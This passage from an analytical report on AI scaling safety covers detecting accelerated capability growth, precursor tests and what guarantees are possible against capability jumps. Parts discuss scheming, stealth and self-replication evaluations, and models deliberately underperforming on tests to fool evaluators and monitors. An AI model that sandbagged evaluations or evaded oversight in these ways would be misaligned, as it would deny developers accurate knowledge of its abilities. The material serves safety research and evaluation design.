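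An alarm will also have its planned false-alarm rate only if the developer knows the old growth rate. Suppose the developer believes ordinary growth is 4 points per step, but it has always been 5. With noise of 2 points, an alarm designed to go off falsely once in 100 steps will do so about once in 20. A developer with data from only a few steps should expect errors of this kind.

### One large jump

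CUSUM reacts to a large jump immediately. If a step from 80 brings 4 points of ordinary growth and a 10-point jump, the measured gain is 14 and the evidence is 8, far above the alarm level of 3. But the alarm comes only after the jump, when the system is already at 94. If the same step had started at 88, the system would have reached 102, and the alarm would have come after the overshoot. If jumps are independent of earlier growth, as the running example assumes, earlier readings contain no information about them, and any alarm before a jump is a false one.

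The alarm is also misleading. Evidence of 8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of growth having doubled, but a gain of 14 is very unusual at either rate. CUSUM compares only those two rates, while the Bayesian method can also include the possibility of a one-off jump. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of a jump averaging 10 points and a 1 per cent chance of a lasting doubling, then after a gain of 14 a one-off jump is about 85 times as likely as a doubling.

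A developer that prefers CUSUM could cap the evidence from any one reading at 2. A lone jump would then raise the total to 2, and an ordinary reading of 4 would bring it back to zero. A lasting change would take at least two steps to trigger the alarm.

Jumps in older technologies often came with a change in the growth rate, so a developer that has just seen a jump should probably use the higher growth allowance for several steps, even if its calculations suggest the jump was a one-off.

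### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The fullest attempt to detect a change in the growth rate of frontier AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The main result, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

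Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and those scores don't fit that account. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. With the new scores, the estimate rose to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had given in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Haiku 5.5.

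Outsiders had the one large reading, but not all of the later ones needed to tell a jump from a lasting change.

The later readings may also contain less information than the same number of independent readings would. dprkay, whose combination of a jump and a steeper slope also fits the data, notes that two of the internal scores have the same dates as public models, and thinks each internal model is a version of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. If so, the two scores in each pair are not independent. They differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year.

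A rough calculation indicates how long detection might take. If growth of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. If a company finishes a model every two months and each measured gain has noise of 2 points (both illustrative figures), CUSUM with one false alarm per 100 models would need about five models, or ten months, to detect the change. In that time the company would gain about 24 points, instead of 13 at the earlier rate. METR published its estimate 13 months after October 2025, and it had better data than any outsider.

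Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like an acceleration.

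The index also measures tasks that are easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI showing that the length of research tasks its AI completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to reading 1.9 as a measure of how fast AI research is speeding up, but it is weaker for a danger such as hacking, where an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked.

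Detecting a change in the growth rate doesn't identify its cause. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of that acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The cause affects what the developer should expect next. Extra growth from a single improvement in training may fade, so raising the growth allowance once may be enough. Growth from AI assistance could increase again as the models improve, and the new allowance would then soon be too low.

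### Other breaks in the record

A change in growth rate is much easier to detect in hindsight. Epoch AI's analysis, which dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, used data up to December 2025, so it had about 20 months of data from after the change. A developer looking for the change in the summer of 2024 would have had only a few months' worth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, such as a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to each of four measures of capability. It then compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Testing on unseen data helps prevent false alarms, since a more flexible curve will nearly always fit the old data better. But it also adds to the delay in detecting a change,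 because the unseen data have to accumulate first.

A developer also has to decide what growth rate to assume after an alarm. When the developer restarts CUSUM, the new baseline rests on only a few readings and can quickly turn out to be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that models' hacking ability doubled every 8 months (a factor of 2.8 per year), then cut the figure to 4.7 months (a factor of 5.9). Newer models exceeded that faster trend too. Either the growth rate had risen again or the 4.7-month estimate had been too slow all along. The allowance was too small in both cases, so the distinction hardly matters for the next step.

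A change in the tests can also be mistaken for a change in growth. When METR (2026) revised its set of programming tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 for the length of task that models can complete fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated task length fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. METR re-estimated the older models too, but a developer that had kept their old scores and used the new tasks only for GPT-5 would have recorded the 55 per cent rise as growth, equivalent to 69 days of progress at the earlier doubling time.

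Measurement may also get worse when it matters most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In the running example, if noise grows from 2 points to 4 while growth doubles, the expected detection delay rises from just over 2 steps to about 6.

### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

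Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, includes a test for a change in the growth rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions. The pace of progress must have doubled, so that one year brings what two would have brought at baseline. The company compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

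Showing that growth has at least doubled takes far more data than showing that it has changed. METR's main interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, so it supports a change, but it extends below and above 2, so it doesn't settle whether growth has doubled. In the running example with noise of 2 points, CUSUM detects a doubling in a little over 2 steps, but the developer would need about 24 steps to estimate the new rate to within a tenth with 95 per cent confidence. A developer that waits for proof of a doubling before acting will therefore act very late.

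Anthropic's documents from 2026 show how hard such a change is to detect. Its public risk report in August said that AI had accelerated progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. KSL quotes METR's overall judgement that the public report "understates the level of acceleration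 that was occurring".

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the speed of research as "in line with current trends". That comparison is reassuring only if the current trend is acceptable. If the growth rate rises by 20 per cent in each period, every new model is close to the latest trend, yet the growth rate has doubled after four periods. CUSUM avoids this problem if the developer keeps the original rate as the baseline until an alarm, rather than updating it with every model.

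In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner notes that an amendment a week later added that the company had already been slow to notice such changes.

The policy can avoid the delay because it applies when the company either observes a doubling or expects one. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that it did not think that model met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research. In the section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on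 this assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. Ajeya Cotra of METR had written that, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, the threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag behind the research, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and the material METR couldn't share included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement of 5 November, in which he promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and on where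 Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

The company's planned responses to the threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats, and testing more systematically whether its models behave as intended. These would help contain a dangerous system, but an incremental scaling policy would also need to change the size of the next permitted step when the threshold is reached, because the old limit was based on the old growth rate.

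### Signals that arrive sooner

A benchmark score is available only after the research behind it has finished, so a developer could run CUSUM on something that changes earlier, such as how much work its staff complete with AI assistance. Anthropic has several such series. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls in October, staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the multiple they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

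The developer can't use these series to set a new growth allowance, because nobody knows how to convert them into index points. Code output, for example, rose eightfold while capability growth roughly doubled. But the developer can notice a change in any of the series without converting it. It could set a sensitive alarm on each one and, if any alarm goes off, run the next full evaluation early to measure whether capability is also growing faster.

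## Testing for precursors of dangerous capabilities

When capability growth speeds up, a developer learns that the next model may be more capable than planned, but not which dangerous ability it might gain. A developer worried about one dangerous ability can test for a precursor, a less dangerous ability that should appear first. If the tests find no precursor, the developer concludes that the dangerous ability is absent too and takes the next scaling step. For this to work, the dangerous ability must require the precursor, and the precursor must appear early enough for the developer to find it and respond.

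### Necessary and correlated precursors

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes precursors as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which an action is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to rob a vault needs locksmithing skills, which require skill with tools, which in turn requires the ability to hold them. Pistillo and Stix took the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold.

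Other precursors are only correlated with a dangerous capability. Until 2024, models with a lower pretraining loss were generally more capable, so a developer might have treated a drop in loss as an early sign of better reasoning. Then o1 showed that much better reasoning didn't require a lower loss.

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a correlated sign appears in 90 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of harmless ones. If the developer doesn't find the sign, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.6 per cent. This reduction is useful, but it depends on a correlation from earlier models that a new training method can break.

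If a precursor is necessary, a negative result on a perfect test for it would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to zero. If the test missed the precursor in one in ten dangerous models and flagged the same 30 per cent of harmless ones, the chance would again be 1.6 per cent. The developer can lower that figure by improving the test, but better testing can't strengthen a weak correlation.

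A skill may also be necessary for only one route to a harm. A thief who can't pick the lock on a vault might still bribe a guard to open it. To rule out the harm, an AI developer therefore has to show that, for every route, the model lacks at least one skill the route requires.

Pistillo and Stix illustrate their method with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Their sequence starts with a model that can reason about itself and about how others can affect it. Later the model can reason about the need to undermine oversight, then lie about its abilities, and finally lie about them even under strong oversight. They argue that a model can't reason about undermining its overseers unless it can first reason that others can affect it. This argument is convincing for planned deception, but a model could also learn during training to hide certain actions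 without reasoning about oversight.

Companies had published lists of precursors before Pistillo and Stix wrote about them. Anthropic's list for autonomous AI included the abilities to accumulate resources, exploit software flaws and deceive people. Pistillo and Stix object that such lists set levels of capability without necessarily showing how one skill depends on another. A model that can't deceive people might still be able to exploit software flaws, so failing one test doesn't rule out the other skills.

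### The lead-time condition

A necessary precursor can't appear after the danger, but it can appear at the same moment. The developer also needs enough lead time, which is the time or amount of scaling between the two:

lead time > evaluation interval + response time.

In the running example, suppose each step takes three months and the precursor appears when the index reaches 88. At ordinary growth, the remaining 12 points to the danger threshold take three steps, so the lead time is nine months. The developer tests after every step. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test and the developer finds it three months later, six months before the index reaches the threshold.

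If finishing the tests and building safeguards takes five months, the developer is ready with one month to spare. If it takes seven, the system crosses the threshold a month before the safeguards are ready. Monthly testing would solve this, since a delay of up to one month before detection plus seven months of work is less than the nine months available.

A developer that will actually halt scaling when it finds the precursor needs much less lead time than one that expects to keep scaling, so it can rely on later precursors. The system stays at about 92 while staff build the safeguards, so the response time includes only confirming the result and stopping. If that takes two weeks, any lead time over three and a half months is enough.

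Maintenance engineers use the same rule for machines. A worn bearing may vibrate noticeably before it fails. The time between the first detectable fault, or potential failure, and the functional failure is called the P-F interval. Engineers inspect more often than once per interval, commonly twice, and check that the remaining time is long enough for a repair. If the interval is eight weeks and they inspect every four, they have at least four weeks to replace the bearing. They can estimate the interval from past bearing failures, but an AI developer has no such record for a dangerous ability that no model has yet had.

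Lead time in months also shrinks when progress speeds up. If a dangerous hacking ability lies two doublings beyond its precursor, the expected lead time falls from 16 months to about 9 under the UK AI Security Institute's revised doubling time, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also reports.

A capability jump can take a system from showing no precursor to being dangerous in one step. Suppose the precursor appears at 88 and the danger at 100. A system just below 88 shows no precursor, but with 4 points of ordinary growth, a jump of more than 8 points will take it past 100. Under the exponential law, the chance of such a jump is about 1 in 45. A 12-point lead therefore gives the same protection against jumps as a 12-point safety margin. To reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need a precursor that appears 43 points before the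 danger, at 57. A precursor still has an advantage over a margin, because the developer doesn't have to know where on the general index the danger lies.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a rule much like the lead-time condition. The company sets alert thresholds meant to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. It may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. The thresholds are defined to cover the time between evaluations, but not the time needed to respond. Google says it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the critical level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. If those safeguards take months to build, the company has to hold the model back in the meantime.

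### Tests of stealth and self-replication

Google tests for two abilities that a model would need to sabotage its developer's work: situational awareness, which means discovering and using relevant details of the setting it is running in, and stealth, which means getting around basic oversight. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites threat modelling by Phuong and colleagues, who considered sabotage of code, research and decisions. They argue that a model needs basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm in these ways.

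The claim is that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to significantly undermine human control, so weakness in either should be enough to rule out that harm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but treated the tests as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The 2026 framework sets a formal level for these abilities, which a model reaches if Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards to internal use if needed.

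Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on the misalignment tests without giving details, and that Google said the new model was too inconsistent to qualify. Outsiders can't calculate a lead time from that.

The UK AI Security Institute has published a longer series of results for self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself that run on other computers. Its benchmark, RepliBench, contains 20 evaluations of the skills this would require, such as passing a bank-style identity check or buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

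The average can be misleading, because a model has to complete every stage to copy itself. Suppose a model always succeeds at two stages, succeeds 40 per cent of the time at a third, and never succeeds at the last. Its average is 60 per cent, but it can't replicate. The institute found a milder version of this pattern, in which the top models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. A developer deciding whether to take another step can learn more from the scores on these later stages than from the average.

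These evaluations are also simplified, and a real attempt would have to go undetected from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute considers current models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are therefore more useful for early warning than for showing that a model is already dangerous.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that performed at or near chance. They found that a weak model can often begin to do a task after fine-tuning even if it can't do it from a prompt. More fine-tuning examples allow still weaker models to succeed. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results:

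E(n) = k · (log n)^α + C.

Here n is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the pretraining loss at which performance begins to improve. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Snell and colleagues predicted when models would succeed without fine-tuning by extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of an open model with 3 billion parameters, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the strongest of the small models to test how far ahead the method could predict. The last column of the table shows their results in scaling steps of 50 per cent more compute.

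| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in compute | Scaling steps |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times | 3.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times | 3.4 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) | 1.9 times | 1.6 |

Predictions from even weaker models failed, some by a wide margin, and one GSM8K prediction failed between two that succeeded. If a developer tested after every step and was willing to halt, the lead would be long enough on all four tasks. If it tested after each fourfold increase, as Anthropic's original rule required, the lead would be long enough only on MMLU, and the developer would have almost no time to respond.

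An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to a model of roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to test the prediction. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 would correspond to a model two to three times larger or smaller than predicted.

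The method is least reliable when jumps are likely. The models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and Snell and colleagues warn that the predictions may not transfer to models trained in other ways. They also suspect fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. To use the method on a dangerous ability, a developer would have to train models to perform the dangerous task and then keep those models secure.

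Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecasts the emergence of induction within a single training run. Induction is the ability to recognise that a sequence has appeared before and copy what came next. Small models do this with attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. A head that attends to the previous token forms first, and the head that does the copying forms later.

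Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. The first head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 training updates before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point. A rule based on training loss predicted the order in which the models would gain the ability just as well, but gave a median of only 50 updates' notice. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new kinds of run. The forecast intervals contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language.

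Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, more than doubled the gap between the precursor and the ability, so Howe replaced the rule's fixed gap with a proportional one. Under the new rule, the ability appears after about 1.19 times as many updates as the precursor. The new rule covered all five runs in a further test.

To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never gain the ability. The precursor formed in none of ten such runs in the original language, but in all ten in another language where looking back one token was useful in its own right. A necessary precursor can therefore appear in a model that will never gain the dangerous ability. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour alongside the precursor removed the false alarms.

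For a three-month training run, 15 per cent is about two weeks. That would be enough time to measure the model's internal components automatically, but not to run a two-week evaluation. Howe's evidence also covers only one ability in small models, trained on a single consumer graphics card. Howe points out that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor of this kind, and that frontier developers have only one run to learn from, with no comparison runs in which the ability can't develop.

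*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found, using ten random seeds for each of five model sizes, that some abilities appear abruptly and at random during training, when the model learns the attention patterns a task requires. A developer might detect those patterns as they form, but couldn't tell from the planned compute and data alone when a particular run will learn them, or whether it will. Monitoring a run may therefore work better than forecasting its capabilities beforehand.

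### Whether precursors come first

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nothing ensures that precursors appear before dangerous capabilities. The same improvement could produce both at once, and a breakthrough could bypass the expected sequence. Better elicitation could also reveal both together, even in a model that developers had already tested.

Threat modelling is the best way to identify precursors that a dangerous capability requires. Analysts start from the harm and work backwards to what a model would need to cause it. Google defines its critical capability levels this way, as the minimal set of capabilities required along the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. If a capability really belongs to that set, no training method can produce the dangerous ability without it.

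This addresses the worry that the dangerous capability might appear before the component, at least on the paths the analysts considered. It doesn't show that any time will pass between the two. If all the components depend on one underlying skill, such as keeping a long plan coherent, they may appear together.

A developer that relies on a gap needs evidence that the components appear at different times. The self-replication results provide some, since models became good at the early stages while still struggling with the later ones. But these results cover only one danger and the training methods of 2023 to 2025. A developer introducing a new training method should assume a shorter lead until it has tested models trained that way.

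### Unlisted abilities, new tools and deliberate failure

A developer can't choose precursors for an ability that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that also trains on genetic data and identifies biological threats that human experts have missed. Pistillo and Stix want developers to identify all possible precursors, but no one can check that such a list is complete. General skills such as planning may be necessary for many unlisted dangers, but current models already have them to some degree, so finding them gives little warning. Because some abilities can't be foreseen, Pachocki's proposal limits loss without trying to predict which abilities will appear below that limit.

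New tools can supply a missing component without further training. Better tools made a large difference in the hacking tests described earlier, and the UK AI Security Institute finds a similar effect in software engineering. On one benchmark in late 2024, the best outside tools raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over a basic setup. Historically, even the strongest new model with basic tools didn't match the previous generation's best combination of model and tools.

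Precursor tests give no advance warning if a tool supplies the last component a model needs for a dangerous capability. The developer can reduce this risk by recording which missing component its safety argument depends on and trying to supply that component in other ways. For example, if a model can't keep access to a stolen server, evaluators can give it software that does so and test whether it can complete the rest of the task. They should repeat these tests whenever a much better tool appears, even if the model hasn't changed. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might learn a missing skill from material it reads while working, so evaluators should also give it manuals and worked examples.

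A model that fails tests on purpose is harder to handle. To do this unprompted, it would have to recognise the test and fail convincingly, so situational awareness and stealth are precursors of deliberate failure. A developer should therefore test for both before relying on any other negative result. But a model that already has both could deliberately fail those tests too, so the developer may get no warning if a model gains both in one jump.

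Models already have part of the ability to fail tests on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute found that models, including open models several generations behind the frontier, could underperform subtly when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of models doing this unprompted. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, though a few noticed the evaluation and acted differently. Precursor tests measure ability, so they can't show whether a model that can fail on purpose will start doing so unprompted.

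Measuring a model's internal activity may help detect deliberate failure, because this doesn't rely only on the model's answers. The institute trained classifiers to do this, and on small models they worked well on both easy and hard tasks. They were less accurate when a larger model had to use external tools in a more complex task. Monitors that read the model's written output also became less accurate, partly because they can confuse honest mistakes with deliberate ones.

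### What precursor testing costs

A necessary precursor is only as reliable as the threat model used to identify it, and building a good threat model takes scarce expertise. For hacking, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases. One or two specialists per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. This careful analysis is still based on attacks that people have already carried out. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

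Developers also have to keep replacing their tests. Google has retired several hacking evaluations because they added little to its main benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in that benchmark's older set, but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. The older set therefore has almost no room left to measure progress, and the newer set can't measure any until a model completes a whole challenge. Evaluators need challenges of intermediate difficulty, or partial credit on the newer set, to see whether the next model is getting closer to solving it.

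The last problem is that alerts can go off long before the danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for hacking, and Gemini 3 Pro still met it, but Google judged both to be below the critical level. An alert that stays on gives staff no new information about the next model. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but after Google revised its framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not. Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real harm. That may be true, but a company under commercial pressure could give the same reason for moving an inconvenient threshold. Google would be more credible if it stated in advance what evidence would justify a change.

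Protecting against jumps makes this problem worse because it requires early alarms. In the running example, the precursor for a 1-in-1,000 risk appears at 57. If growth stays ordinary and the developer continues scaling, staff will work under an active alarm for more than two and a half years before the system reaches 100. If the developer halts at 57, it gives up as much progress as it would with a 43-point safety margin.

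One compromise is to respond more strongly to each successive precursor. Pistillo and Stix recommend reporting each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as the developer finds it, and tightening information security as models get closer to the dangerous capability. A developer could similarly start building safeguards at the first precursor, test more often at the second and halt at the third. Every precursor then leads to action, and this disrupts development less than halting at the first one. But if the developer continues scaling before the safeguards are ready, it loses the early precursor's protection against large jumps.

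## What can be guaranteed once jumps are possible

The original scaling rule, c + L·d < D, came with a proof that no permitted step would cross the danger threshold. Margins, heavy-tailed priors, frequent tests, alarms and precursors can make an overshoot less likely when jumps are possible, but none of them restores the proof. A developer who still wants a proof has to settle for a weaker guarantee or make stronger assumptions.

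### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppose a developer plans twenty scaling steps. Safety with certainty means none of the twenty can cause an overshoot. LoSBO, which relies only on a Lipschitz bound and an error limit, guarantees this if both are correct. Safety with high probability means the chance of any overshoot during the twenty steps is at most some small figure, such as 1 in 100. SafeOpt's original guarantee is of this kind.

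A bounded failure rate limits overshoots to a fraction α of the steps. If α is 10 per cent, at most two of the twenty steps may overshoot. Bounded harm limits the damage any one overshoot can do, but not the number of overshoots.

A developer that promises safety with high probability has to say what period that probability covers. A 1-in-1,000 chance of overshoot at each step adds up to about a 2 per cent chance over twenty steps.

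### Why test results alone are never enough

Suppose the developer has tested systems at three levels of input and measured scores of 72, 76 and 80. These scores fit a capability curve that keeps rising by 4 points a step, but they also fit one that jumps to 130 at the fourth level. A rule that depends only on test results must make the same decision in both cases. If it permits the fourth step, the system overshoots on the second curve.

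The same construction works for any finite list of passed tests, so a rule that depends only on test results cannot guarantee against overshoot unless it never permits a step.

Safe-learning researchers tend to treat the need for assumptions as obvious. Fiedler and colleagues write that progress clearly requires some restriction on the unknown function. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster.

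Randomizing the rule doesn't help. If the rule permits the fourth step 30 per cent of the time, the system has a 30 per cent chance of overshooting on the second curve. To keep the chance of overshooting below 1 per cent on every possible curve, the rule would have to block the step more than 99 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect record of capability at every input level up to the present would not determine how much capability the next step adds. Testing continuously during the step would let the developer stop the run when the score reached 90, but only if capability can't skip levels and the developer can react immediately.

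A leap from 80 to 130 may well be extremely unlikely, but the tests can't show that. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, and both curves predict 72, 76 and 80. If the developer thought the second curve a thousand times less likely than the first before testing, it should still think so afterwards. Any confidence that the leap won't happen has to come from another source, such as a theory of how capabilities arise or the record of other technologies.

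The developer could also measure the model's internal activity rather than rely on test results alone. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a 2026 analysis of testing from the outside, considers models that behave differently in situations evaluators rarely sample. If such situations are rare enough relative to the number of tests, some error remains however the evaluators choose their questions. Measuring internal activity can avoid these limits, but only for a model that already exists. To predict the next model's internals from the current model, the developer would have to assume something about how much they can change in one step.

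The argument also assumes that the earlier scores were right, which is optimistic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if a harm is rare enough, failing to find it within a fixed testing budget is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For example, if a model does harm in 1 of every 10,000 trials, 1,000 independent trials will find no harm about 90 per cent of the time.

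### A known largest jump

Every positive result gets around the impossibility argument by adding an assumption. The simplest is that jumps can add at most J points in one step. In the section on safety margins, J was an allowance that a jump might exceed with some small accepted probability. Here no jump can exceed it. A step of size d can then add at most L·d + J, and the rule becomes: take the step only if

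c + L·d + J < D.

The earlier induction still works with L·d + J in place of L·d, so capability remains below D after every step. If the tests are imperfect, the developer must also add the allowances for measurement error and missed capability.

In the running example, if J is 10, the developer may take a step from 80, which can raise the index to at most 94, and another from 84, which can raise it to at most 98. The rule forbids a step from 88. If J is 16 or more, the rule forbids even the step from 80. J must cover all the jumps that can occur in one step, so if two 10-point jumps could coincide, J would be 20.

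The developer now has to stop at least J points short of the threshold, no matter how small its steps are, whereas the original rule let it get as close as it liked.

The proof depends on having the right value of J, which can't be determined from past jumps, just as L couldn't be determined from past growth. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the same problem for SafeOpt, whose user has to supply a bound on how irregular the unknown function is. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates how irregular each one is, and uses a value near the highest as the bound. They proved that the algorithm is safe with high probability and used it to control simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, a rod that has to be balanced upright.

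By their formula, 64 random functions are enough for a bound that holds with 90 per cent probability, at 99 per cent confidence. But the proof assumes that the real function's irregularity comes from the same probability distribution as the simulated functions' irregularity. A developer could similarly simulate thousands of histories of AI progress and set J from the largest jumps. That J would be reliable only if real progress behaved like the simulation, whose author would have chosen how large the jumps could be.

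### Safety with high probability

A developer that doesn't know the largest jump may still be willing to assume a distribution of jump sizes. The chance of at least one overshoot is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, so the developer can then keep the total risk over twenty steps to at most 1 in 1,000 by allowing each step a risk of at most 1 in 20,000.

In the running example, keeping the risk to 1 in 1,000 over the whole run requires a jump allowance of 10 · ln 1,000, or about 69 points, under the exponential law and about 333 points under the Pareto law with α = 1.5. The choice of tail matters far more here than when the developer accepted that risk for each step separately, which gave allowances of 39 and 45 points.

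### Treating the next step like the previous ones

There is a way to get a probability without choosing a tail. Call the gains from past steps and the next step exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. The largest of n + 1 exchangeable gains is equally likely to fall in any position. The chance that the next gain exceeds all n earlier ones is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). (It can be lower if gains can tie.)

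The Epoch index has had 25 record-setting steps. After that many steps, the chance that the next gain will exceed every earlier one is at most 1 in 26, or just under 4 per cent, whether gains follow a bell curve, an exponential distribution or a power law. A developer could therefore take the next step only if a gain as large as the largest so far would leave the system below the threshold.

The bound improves slowly. A developer that wants a bound of 1 in 1,000 needs 999 past steps, which would take nearly 250 years at one step a quarter. The bound also does not indicate how large a record-breaking gain would be.

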